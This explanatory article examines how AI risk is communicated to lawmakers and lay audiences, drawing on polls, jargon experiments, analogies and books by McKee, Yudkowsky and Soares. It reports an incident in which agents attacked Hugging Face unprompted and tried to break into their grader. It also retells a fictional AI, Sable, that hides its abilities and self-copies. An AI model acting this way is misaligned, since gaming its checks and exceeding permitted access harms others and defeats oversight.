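# Communicating AI risk to policymakers and non-specialists

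## The risk being explained and the people it is explained to

Communicating AI risk means explaining to people with no training in artificial intelligence why advanced AI systems might cause large-scale harm. The harm could come from misuse or loss of control, and ranges up to human extinction. Scientists, campaigners, authors and, lately, the heads of AI companies do this in books, interviews, open letters and meetings with lawmakers. Most policymakers are non-specialists, whether they are elected lawmakers, legislative staff or officials who shape rules.

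Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Superintelligence means an AI system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, but in American politics the word is also used more loosely. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*, President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that AI in general should be called superintelligence, because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. A lawmaker and a scientist in the same meeting may therefore mean different things by the word.

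### The argument and the objections to it

Communicators differ a good deal over tone, but most of them want the listener to follow roughly the same reasoning:

1. AI systems are becoming more capable, and quickly.
2. Their developers cannot fully control what the systems do.
3. Methods of control will not catch up by themselves.
4. The more capable a system is, the more harm it can do when it escapes control or when somebody misuses it.
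5. So systems much more capable than today's could do very great harm.

The conclusion depends on the line about methods of control, which is easy to leave out. If control improved as fast as capability, rapid progress would be no cause for alarm.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave two reasons for alarm that closely match the opening lines of the argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI systems had begun to help build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His other reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and they also tried to break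 into the program that graded their work. Amodei conceded that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet. This is one man's forecast. He is well informed but has a stake in the matter, and a sceptic will question the step from the incident to the forecast.

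Few communicators claim to know how a catastrophe would unfold. On Clearer Thinking's *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), Darren McKee, who wrote an introductory book on the subject, compares this to chess. He would certainly lose to the best chess program, but he could not say by which moves. He also separates how dangerous a very capable system would be from when one will arrive. A listener may accept all five lines and still think they concern a distant century.

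A sceptic may deny that AI progress will continue far enough to matter, or may argue that a break-in by badly supervised software is a security fault of the kind engineers routinely repair, and that only conjecture links it to extinction. The lack of precedent helps the sceptic's case. McKee himself told his interviewer that with AI "everyone is kind of guessing", and that forecasters have little to project from when something has never happened. He added that some guesses are better than others, and that refusing to choose amounts to siding with those who would do nothing. Both points are fair, but neither shows that catastrophe is probable. Trump was more dismissive in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), where he called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for claims about things that would not happen.

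Other critics criticize the speaker. Amodei lists hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture among the charges his company has faced. Regulatory capture is the bending of rules to suit the firms they are meant to restrain. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies call the industry's fears overblown or self-serving. A selfish motive makes the warning less convincing to anyone who cannot check the reasoning and has to take the speaker's word, though it would not make the warning false.

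Other critics oppose slowing AI development without disputing that it is dangerous. Trump sees AI as a contest with China that the United States would lose by slowing down. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues that a slowdown would mean losing benefits, and that the companies should instead devote at least 75 percent of their computing power to serving users and get on with curing disease. The columnist concedes more than the title suggests, since the plan would take computing power away from recursive self-improvement, which the columnist considers the real danger. Amodei argues that researchers could not have made good use of the slowdown campaigners sought in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach them much about alignment. He thinks this has changed. A communicator who describes the danger more vividly does not answer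 someone who already accepts it but fears China more.

### The 2023 statement and the state of things in late 2026

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The organisers noted in their post *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed, but none from Meta.

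The statement was deliberately short. According to its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part, people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave Vincent a plainer reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

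Later messages lean on that sentence because a speaker can recite it in ten seconds, it ties an unfamiliar danger to two familiar ones, and its signatories include people who build the technology and can hardly be accused of not understanding it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was still drawing on the builders' testimony in December 2026. In WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, he says that the companies themselves are telling everyone there is a good chance that human life ends if they succeed, and he compares the enterprise to Russian roulette. But the signed sentence gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy. It supports its conclusion with the signatories' authority and not with reasons, so a listener who distrusts them has nothing else to weigh. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*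 (2026) found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust may affect Hinton and Bengio less than it affects Altman.

Public attention did not last. In March 2026, the podcast page for *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and school, even though Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* only the year before. The Hugging Face incident revived the subject. Townhall reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", and Amodei's essay of that name followed. At the end of September, he and five other company heads signed a voluntary accord with Trump on safety audits.

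The positions have hardened since. Speaking to Asian and Pacific leaders in November, Trump called AI "almost completely good" and promised to let nothing "control or stifle" it. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. The same day, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation, including speed limits on self-improvement. He wants the government to have the power to temporarily halt a dangerous model, and his company has delayed the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. He still calls a general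 pause infeasible and undesirable.

In early December, White House officials met the companies to follow up on the accord. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the firms promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, while Trump maintained that nobody can slow the technology. Congress may disagree. Democrats won the midterm elections and will take control in the new year, and bills already circulating range from mandatory incident reporting to Senator Bernie Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence. WPXI describes no consensus among lawmakers on which of these proposals should become law.

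### Three kinds of listener

General readers have a few minutes for an article or a few evenings for a book, and they don't have to finish either. What they know about AI varies widely, and much of it comes from films. They have some power, but it is limited to voting every few years, writing letters, donating and talking to other people.

A lawmaker has far more power than an ordinary voter but hardly more time to learn about AI. The subject changes quickly, and lawmakers must follow it alongside everything else they vote on. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, judges that the average member of Congress probably had little idea what was going on in the field. Institutions are also slow, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.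 Lawmakers also have to defend their positions in public, so a message that persuades them in private may still be useless if it doesn't give them a sentence they can repeat to voters.

A lawmaker's staff decide much of what the lawmaker reads and whom the lawmaker meets, and they draft questions and amendments. A staff member who covers technology can spend hours on a subject the lawmaker spends ten minutes on, and can ask difficult follow-up questions about costs or existing law. Few staff members are AI specialists, but they can use details that would confuse a general reader.

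### What the public fears

Polls from autumn 2026 show that Americans are already worried about AI before any campaigner speaks to them. A Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a different poll, in which about two-thirds see a moderate risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a national survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% say AI is developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans say it is too fast, and people under 30 worry more than people over 60.

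Asked to choose in a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. Many campaigners focus most of their effort on loss of control, which is the lesser of the two fears. The AP-NORC respondents also cared about jobs. Nearly 80% wanted the government to protect workers, and about the same share wanted AI kept under human control.

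Support for stopping AI development depends on the choices that the pollster offers. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% of respondents preferred to slow down and 30% chose a halt until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want development slowed but not stopped. Yet Townhall cites a September poll in which a majority favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development. The gap may come from the questions, since someone who prefers a slowdown could well support a halt if the poll offers nothing milder.

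These figures measure people's fears and preferences, and are a poor guide to what they know. When Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, explained the danger to AP reporters, he cited *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main concern was self-driving trucks.

### Four things a message may change

A message about AI risk can improve understanding, so that listeners can explain why a capable system might do harm. It can also raise concern, win support for a particular policy, or lead to action, such as calling a representative or, for a lawmaker, introducing a bill. People who design messages tend to hope that each of these effects will lead to the next, but often it does not.

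Theusch is concerned but knows little of the argument, and his concern doesn't lead him to act because "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". He lacks what persuasion researchers call efficacy, the belief that something can be done and that he can do it. A well-read sceptic, by contrast, can recite all five lines of the argument and remain unconcerned. People can also support a policy without fear. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% of respondents must back the standards without sharing the concern. People who share the concern also draw opposite conclusions from it. Amodei wants to slow down but opposes a pause, while a new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants all frontier development to stop, so a message that only raised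 concern would help both.

Much of the evidence about which messages work comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different messages and compare their answers. Random assignment matters because people who choose to read a book on AI risk were probably more worried than other people beforehand, so comparing readers with non-readers would overstate the book's effect on worry.

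Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 adults. Half read a blunt message that states the speaker's worst expectation without softening it, and half read a page about gardening. Everyone then rates a law on safety testing from 0 to 100. The gardening group averages 60 and the other group 64, so the message's estimated effect is 4 points. To compare this with studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 20, the effect size is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2, which is small by a common rule of thumb. If answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the blunt message would outscore about 58% of the gardening group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Chance produces some gap between any two groups. With a thousand people in each, the margin of error is about plus or minus 1.8 points,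 so the true effect probably lies between 2 and 6 points.

An effect of that size might decide a close referendum, though nobody would notice it in a single reader. It was measured only through an answer that people gave minutes after reading and that committed them to nothing, which does not show whether any of them would remember the message a month later or call a lawmaker's office. Where 86% already favour safety standards, no message can add more than 14 points, so a weak result may only mean that few people remained to persuade.

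## Explaining AI risk without technical language

An explanation is accessible when a non-specialist can follow it and could repeat the reasoning to someone else. The writer replaces specialist concepts with familiar ones but keeps the argument. For example, AI safety researchers use the phrase "orthogonality thesis" for the claim that a system can be highly intelligent and pursue almost any goal. "A very clever system need not have aims we would approve of" is nearly the same claim in ordinary words, and anyone who disputes the thesis can dispute this sentence on the same grounds. "A very clever system will turn against us" is just as easy to read, but it is a much stronger claim, and refuting it would not refute the thesis.

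The difference between an accurate simplification and a false one is often a single word. Developers cannot fully control what their systems do, but without "fully" that sentence would be false, since people can ask a chatbot for a polite letter and get one. A writer can catch such errors by asking a specialist whether she would put her name to the plain version.

### Plain words and technical ones

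Darren McKee wrote *Uncontrollable*, his introduction to AI risk, for people who might pick up a non-fiction book about AI but have no background in science. In online comments, McKee said this audience includes many influential people. He reasoned that a book for scientific readers would lose everyone else, while scientific readers would probably keep reading a general book if it was engaging.

In the 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, he told Spencer Greenberg that specialists forget how much they have learned and fall back on shortcuts. His book therefore leaves out the orthogonality thesis and conditional probability, the latter at least by name. He explains probability with weather forecasts, because nearly everyone has seen an 80% chance of rain. He also avoids the academic habit of listing what he is not saying. He gives consciousness only about a paragraph, reasoning that a virus does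 plenty of harm without it.

Experiments give this policy some support. For *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication* (2019), Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues asked 650 Americans to read short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, and the rest read versions with plain substitutes. On a seven-point scale of how easy the reading felt, the jargon group averaged 4.57 and the plain group 5.27. Letting some participants see definitions by moving the mouse over a term made no measurable difference to these ratings.

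Ohio State News' *The use of jargon kills people's interest in science, politics* reports that people in this experiment who had read the jargon were also less interested in science afterwards and felt less qualified to discuss it. Hillary Shulman, one of the researchers, told We Rep STEM that many of the plain-text readers felt "empowered". A glossary at the back of a book on AI is therefore probably a poor substitute for rewriting the chapters in plain language.

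People who found the paragraphs harder to read also tended to resist the message more and see the technology as riskier. Those paragraphs introduced new technologies, so a reader who resisted them could easily come to distrust the technology. A reader who resists a warning about AI distrusts the warning instead, so the finding doesn't show that jargon would help a campaigner make AI look dangerous.

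*Don't dumb it down* (Shulman and Bullock, 2020) tested how jargon affects warnings and advice. In the spring of 2020, 393 people read messages about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy, with or without technical terms. Jargon lowered the ease of reading by 0.47 points for floods and 0.74 for emergency policy, and harder reading went with lower credibility and a weaker sense of risk. The study found no such effect for COVID-19. Shulman and Bullock think frightened people were willing to make the effort, but the terms may also have been familiar after weeks of news coverage. A message about AI to a busy lawmaker is probably more like the flood messages than the COVID-19 ones.

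Technical words seem to give the writer some authority even though they make the text harder to read, which the usual advice leaves out. In the study's tables, among people who found the text equally easy, the technical version scored 0.35 points higher on credibility and met 0.29 points less resistance. For the flood message, that drop in resistance roughly cancels the 0.26 points of extra resistance that came from harder reading.

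Jargon may give an explanation authority it doesn't deserve. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. Some participants read that crushed candy gives off light because crushing candy can result in light, which explains nothing. Others read an equally empty version in which "charged leptons collide", and found it more satisfying, by 0.68 points when the jargon was added to the original sentence and 0.40 when it replaced part of it. Readers assumed that the unfamiliar words filled the gap, even when the researchers had made the words up. Complete explanations gained nothing from jargon. A reader who doesn't know what "misaligned" means may likewise accept "The system becomes dangerous because it is misaligned", although the sentence explains nothing to them.

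Cruz and Lombrozo also found that having participants write their own explanation of the phenomenon lowered their satisfaction with the jargon version by 0.42 points. McKee gave his drafts to acquaintances who knew nothing of AI safety and tried his examples on different people. A writer who does this should ask test readers to explain the point back, because asking whether they liked the draft would favor jargon.

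Jurors, like lawmakers, must settle technical questions using other people's evidence. Stetson University's *You Mean He Ran Away From the Car* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 people read expert testimony from a fictional fraud case, written in either legal jargon or plain language. According to UF News' *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026), the jargon led to more guilty verdicts and left people less certain of their own performance.

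Some psychologists worry that easy prose makes readers overconfident. Fradera describes a 73-person German experiment by Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues, in which accessible science articles discouraged people from consulting experts. The researchers say in Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* that a simple account may leave the impression of a fairly complete picture. Someone who reads an easy book on AI risk could feel ready to settle a question on which leading researchers disagree.

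The evidence that plain language makes a writer seem less expert has since weakened. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, looked for this effect among 1,192 people and did not find it. Readers also credited the plain writer with more integrity and goodwill. This study deserves more weight because it had sixteen times as many participants as the earlier one.

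### The order of the explanation

McKee identifies the concept behind a debate in AI safety and opens the chapter with an example of that concept from outside AI. He can do this because most of the concepts are not specific to AI. People in every line of work respond to incentives, compete with one another and act under uncertainty. His first full chapter hardly mentions AI and covers what human intelligence has achieved, from baking cookies to flying. He likes to tell readers that in 1901 one of the Wright brothers thought powered flight was 50 years away.

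Each chapter begins with a short overview and ends with its key messages, usually between four and eight, because people put a book down, come back a week later and have forgotten the point that the next chapter depends on. Some claims need technical detail to be convincing, though. McKee kept the book's most technical passage, which explains how image generators work, because he thought people needed some reason to believe that nobody understands these systems, beyond being told so.

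He discusses the danger and its timing in separate chapters. Someone who denies that AI will do great harm within five years may doubt that very capable systems are coming, or may expect them but think them harmless, and asking only about the next five years doesn't reveal which view they hold. In conversation, Greenberg similarly asks people to imagine an AI that does a job as well as 99% of the people in it, talks through what would follow, and leaves the date until later.

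McKee's answer to listeners who accept the danger but think it is distant is that societies usually take years or decades to organise against a problem, so even a danger 20 years away is a reason to start now.

### Comparisons and where they break down

Reward hacking is researchers' term for a system scoring well on a measure without doing what its makers wanted the measure to track. McKee compares it to a host who runs out of time before a party and stuffs the mess into a cupboard. The comparison shows that reward hacking takes neither malice nor stupidity, and readers believe it because they have done the same themselves. But the host knows what a clean room is and knows she is cheating, while a program may have nothing to go on except the measure. McKee's other example, a program that was told not to lose at Tetris and paused the game indefinitely, is closer. Neither example shows how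 serious the consequences could be, so a reader could fairly conclude that reward hacking is a nuisance.

McKee is certain that he would lose to the best chess program, though he cannot name the moves that would beat him. His example shows that a forecaster can be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will happen. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point with an ice cube in hot water. Nobody can trace every molecule, but the ice melts. People can be certain in both cases because they have seen ice melt and have lost games to computers many times, but nobody has yet observed a superintelligence.

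Chess players have already agreed to be opponents, so the comparison also assumes that AI would oppose us, which is the point in dispute. Chess players also start with equal forces, whereas people would start with control of the power stations, the police and the off switch. A mediocre player can beat a champion who gives up enough pieces, so a sceptic may reply that the outcome depends on the size of our head start.

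Newcomers often ask why nobody could switch a dangerous system off. McKee answers by comparing it to the internet, which hospitals and global commerce depend on and which has no off switch. If there were one, governments would have to agree on when to use it, and terrorists would want to get hold of it. His milder example is the smartphone, which people choose freely but then cannot easily give up. Both comparisons show how dependence could make a shutdown too disruptive long before it became physically impossible.

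Greenberg objected that the internet has no aims of its own, while an AI agent might work against the people trying to stop it. McKee agreed, and called such analogies "mental stepping stones". The comparison with the internet understates the danger by leaving out this resistance, but it also overstates how hard a shutdown would be, because one company can unplug a system in its own data centre far more easily than the world could unplug a global network. The comparison fits only once many copies of an AI system are running in many countries, which McKee himself said was some years away.

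McKee conveys the size of the gap between people and a superintelligence by telling readers that they are a superintelligence compared with their four-year-old selves. Adults do things every day that they could not have imagined at four. Perhaps no other comparison makes a difference in ability so easy to feel, because readers have been on both sides of it. Unfortunately, the comparison is also comforting. Adults mostly look after four-year-olds, and few bear ill will towards the child they used to be, so a reader might reasonably infer that a superintelligence would be kind to us.

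None of these comparisons supports the claim that methods of controlling AI will not catch up by themselves. McKee's pandemic example comes closest. He imagines someone in December 2019 reading The Economist's preview of 2020, which did not mention a pandemic, and he said the world was no better prepared for the next one. When Greenberg asked whether he really believed that, McKee softened this to "I think it's mixed". A communicator who wants to support the claim about control would do better to describe the state of safety research.

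Readers like analogies but may not learn much from them. In the second experiment of *The Promise and Limitations of Using Analogies to Improve Decision-Relevant Understanding*, 190 people read about climate change with or without a medical analogy. Those given the analogy rated the passage as more helpful, and the analogy accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. It had no effect on readers' knowledge of climate science in this experiment or the first.

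For a comparison to work, the audience also has to know the familiar half and see which of its features matter. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?* gives the example of selective breeding, which explains evolution only to people who know how breeders work. McKee uses pizza, phones and housework, which readers already know, but they may still carry over the wrong feature. The simplest safeguard is to say where the comparison stops holding, as Greenberg did with the internet.

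### Parables, scenarios and a calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares often open chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a parable. In one that Johnson retells, bird-like aliens care intensely about keeping a "correct" number of stones in their nests. The correct numbers happen to be prime, but the aliens have no concept of primes and simply feel that some numbers are right. The parable illustrates how a creature can sincerely hold values that look pointless to outsiders, and how an AI system might skillfully pursue a goal that looks just as pointless to us.

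McKee's everyday examples include no equivalent of an alien species. He shows how hard it is to decide whose values a system should follow by describing four people trying to order a pizza, but all four have human tastes. An invented species also has no misleading associations, but readers must learn the aliens' customs before they can apply them to AI, and a made-up species cannot be evidence for anything. Johnson enjoyed the parables but was not persuaded, because a storyteller can twist a story to prove almost any point. He quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who called the parables "a poor substitute for arguments".

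Their comparison with evolution has more substance, because evolution did happen. It shaped people to seek nourishing food, and they ended up loving ice cream. The book argues that training may similarly produce a system with aims its makers never intended. MacAskill objects that evolution is blind, whereas developers are trying to align a model and can watch it, correct it and look inside it. Following this dispute brings readers to the most important question in the argument, which is whether methods of control will keep up with AI.

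*Explaining seasonality increases perceived effectiveness of influenza vaccination* summarizes earlier research on stories in science communication. Several studies found that people learn about as much from stories as from plain exposition, and some suggest that exposition is better at connecting new facts with what readers already know. A story may help people who know very little by giving them a structure for the facts, but it may also distract from those facts. The story about the nest aliens might therefore help a complete beginner more than a legislative aide who has already read several briefings.

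The centre of the book is a longer story about human extinction. In Johnson's summary, an AI system called Sable hides its abilities from its makers and copies itself to other machines. It then causes a wave of cancers that leaves people dependent on treatments designed by AI. Eventually, Sable's factories and power plants produce so much heat that the oceans boil. By then, Johnson felt that he had entered science fiction.

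Suppose that a story of this kind has five steps and that a reader gives each an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

A reader who finds every step likely should still think the whole story more likely false than true, and a sixth step would lower its probability to about 26%. Yet the details make the story easy to picture. Greenberg called this a double-edged sword, since specific scenarios usually turn out to be wrong, but without them people are left with abstractions.

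The steps are probably not independent. The skill that lets a system hide its abilities might also help it with the later steps. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the others has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that they all happen is about 65%. But early trouble might also put people on their guard, which would make the later steps less likely.

The chance of catastrophe can also be higher than the chance of any one story about how it happens. If there were ten unrelated routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 40%. A sceptic should challenge the assumption that the routes are unrelated. If every route needs a system that is already out of control, and the chance of that is 10%, then the total can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are. The communicator then has to argue about that shared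 step, because adding an eleventh route would make little difference.

Vagueness does not solve the problem. McKee concedes that telling people a system will be smarter than everyone and able to do anything does not help. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a certain vagueness by comparing us to an Aztec warrior who had never seen a gun and could not have predicted how one would kill him. Johnson understood why they made this argument but thought it came across as weak.

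McKee, a former foresight analyst, suggests thinking through several plausible futures without claiming that any of them will happen. One exercise is to suppose that a very capable system arrives in 10, 20 or 30 years and ask what must have happened first in each case. A communicator could similarly present two or three short scenarios as examples. McKee warns against rejecting a scenario because it sounds silly. In 2006 nobody would have believed that a government would offer free marijuana to people who got vaccinated during a pandemic, but he says Washington State later did.

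### The Terminator

Many people's picture of AI catastrophe comes from *The Terminator*. McKee has met people who accept the danger because they saw the film and others who dismiss it because the film is fiction, but neither reason would hold up under questioning.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could destroy people without hating them, by using the material they are made of for something else. The argument for AI risk doesn't require robots that have bodies, hunt people down or travel through time, as in *The Terminator*. Someone who finds the film's metal skeleton with glowing eyes ridiculous may wrongly think they have answered the argument.

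McKee kept robots off the cover of his book and almost entirely out of the text. He accepts that the robot image crudely conveys that machines can be dangerous, but he would like anyone who uses it to say which parts are realistic.

A better picture is hard to find. Johnson points out that nuclear war has the mushroom cloud and the ruins of Hiroshima, but nobody has comparable images for an algorithm in a server farm. He finished the book no more worried about superintelligence than before.

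### A real incident in place of an invented one

Johnson had another reason for doubt, which many AI users would share. He wrote in January 2026 that he had never seen an AI system pursue an intent of its own, but six months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

A speaker can tell that story in a few sentences. A listener needs to know who attacked whom, that nobody had asked for the attack and that the damage was minimal. Explaining how the agents got in would add nothing to the argument and might help someone imitate them.

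The incident explains the risk better than the cupboard example. The agents tried to break into the program that graded their work, and listeners can easily understand this because it is much like a pupil breaking into the examiner's office. They can also look the incident up, and they don't have to multiply a chain of probabilities, because it has already happened. Only the forecast based on it is uncertain. A speaker should give the forecast in a separate sentence and name the person who made it, so that a listener who rejects Dario Amodei's forecast about the internet can still accept the facts.

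The choice of verbs matters because "rebelled" and "escaped" bring back the image of the Terminator, while "attacked" and "tried to break in" describe behaviour and leave open whether the agents wanted anything. McKee similarly says that the systems act as if they have goals, which is enough for the argument.

The incident supports the claim that developers cannot fully control their systems, but it does not show that control won't improve. Some listeners may find it reassuring because the damage was so small. One incident also doesn't show how often such things happen. A legislative aide may well ask how many agents ran that month without attacking anyone, and a speaker who doesn't know should say so.

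## How the introductory books are pitched and received

The best-known introductions to AI risk were all finished before July 2026, so none describes the Hugging Face incident. They had to persuade readers with reasoning, comparisons and expert testimony instead. They differ in how certain they sound and how much they ask of the reader.

### Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide public in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. He argued that people would struggle to control a superintelligence and that it might take over the world to achieve its goals. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, still describes his arguments as influential but lists the book among those that take a long time to read. Its list of introductions for people with no prior knowledge includes Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*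 (2019). Russell also discusses remedies, especially those from his own research centre, which aims to train machines to learn what people want by interacting with them.

### *Uncontrollable*

In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk* (2023), McKee said he wrote *Uncontrollable* because newcomers to AI safety could find plenty of posts, podcasts and articles, but no up-to-date book devoted to the subject and written for them. His claim depends on "up-to-date", since Russell's book was only four years old, but ChatGPT had appeared since it was published. McKee warned people who already followed the subject that they would find little new, and suggested the book for friends, relatives and "some policy makers".

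McKee's central claim is that AI is improving rapidly and that we may not be able to fully align or control advanced systems. His message is measured. He says the uncertainty is great and concludes that we should be prudent and act now. He also tries to sound hopeful. In a passage from the book that he quotes online, he tells readers that small groups now make most decisions about AI, and that those people will decide the future of anyone who doesn't engage with the issues.

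In *Uncontrollable* (2025), a review of McKee's book, the blogger Bayesian Investor reports that McKee wants a national effort to "develop safe, advanced AI in this decade". McKee's proposals include labels on AI-generated content, stricter liability for AI companies and public money for alignment research. The blogger thought most of this would only make people think 10% more carefully and then carry on much as before. He also doubted the comparison with the Apollo programme, because Apollo employed rocket scientists of proven ability, whereas alignment researchers can't agree on which of their ideas are promising.

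McKee kept his proposals modest on purpose. He thought it was a better strategy to argue for something desirable, safe AI innovation, than to argue for stopping, and that strict enough safety requirements might slow development anyway. Lawmakers can also defend "safe innovation" in public more easily than a ban. But a reader badly frightened by the book may think labels and liability rules are too small a response to a threat that could end the world. One admirer, who offered free copies to anyone who asked, still wished McKee had called for a global moratorium.

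The blogger Bayesian Investor considered McKee's book by far the best introduction for people who know little about AI. Most of his complaints were about overconfidence, which is surprising because the book stresses uncertainty so much. Early on, McKee predicts superintelligence within 10 years, but later he says it might take 10 or 30. He also uses weaker definitions than usual, such as a system "more intelligent than most of us", and doesn't quite explain why a misaligned system would lead to extinction. From McKee's analysis alone, the blogger would have expected people to end up safe but living rather pointless lives, like the humans in the film *WALL-E*.

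McKee has defended his dramatic cover. He could have used a question mark or a milder picture, but he pointed out that safety researchers and the heads of leading AI companies believe the technology could lead to extinction, which he called "an alarming fact about the world". He said the inside of the book is "more nuanced and cautious".

That is a fair defence of an alarming picture, but a weaker defence of the title. McKee argues that we *may* not be able to *fully* control advanced AI, but the title is "Uncontrollable". Most people who see a book in a shop never open it, so they take away a blunter claim than the one he makes.

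### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and Nate Soares is its president. MIRI mainly did technical research for about two decades, but since around 2022 it has concentrated on raising the alarm. Its newsletter item *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name the institute's "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI". In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as concise, at about 60,000 words, and meant for a broad audience.

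*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, every person on Earth will die. MIRI (2025) reprinted this thesis in a fundraising appeal. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that they are not exaggerating, but they also say the situation is not hopeless, because nobody has built such a system yet and people can still prevent it.

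Yudkowsky and Soares ask for far more than McKee does. According to Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, they want a treaty among the leading countries to ban further AI progress, inspectors to monitor any large collection of AI chips, and a ban on research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train. Countries that stay outside the treaty would face military strikes as a last resort. The ban would last for decades, to give people time to find a safer way forward. They ask officials to signal that they are open to a treaty, and ordinary readers to talk to people they know, protest and vote.

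Alexander once asked MIRI why he should recommend a grant to it over better-connected organisations, and it answered "moral clarity". He and most people in the field put the chance of catastrophe at perhaps 5 to 30 percent and look for the least bad next step. MIRI, as far as he can tell, puts it at 95 percent or more and considers such steps hopelessly small. The two books' proposals follow from these estimates, since people who think catastrophe nearly certain can hardly recommend labels on AI-generated pictures, while those who put it at 10 percent will hesitate to threaten air strikes.

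Yudkowsky and Soares sound as alarmed in the text of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as they do in its title, but the title covers superintelligence built by any method, while their thesis is about systems built with something like today's methods. Someone who knows only the title could easily think that they consider safe superintelligence impossible. The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, repeats the conclusion, while the British one, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, at least presents the book as an argument.

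Some people who saw the cover before publication disliked it. One commenter under Soares's announcement said that a professional designer's opinion would not change his mind, and asked for alternative covers to be tested on ordinary people. Such a test would have been easy to run and more useful than a debate about taste among people who already intended to buy the book.

### McKee's review of the 2025 book

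McKee, who wrote *Uncontrollable*, reviewed the newer book under the heading "An Unfortunate Miss" and declared his conflict of interest. He had hoped that it would replace *Uncontrollable* as the book to give an interested layperson, but decided that his own was the better introduction, and he offered a free copy to anyone who would compare the two. He argued that the choice matters because the people campaigners want to reach read only a couple of non-fiction books a year and are unlikely to read two about AI. In a later comment he worried that the campaign would succeed in selling "the wrong book".

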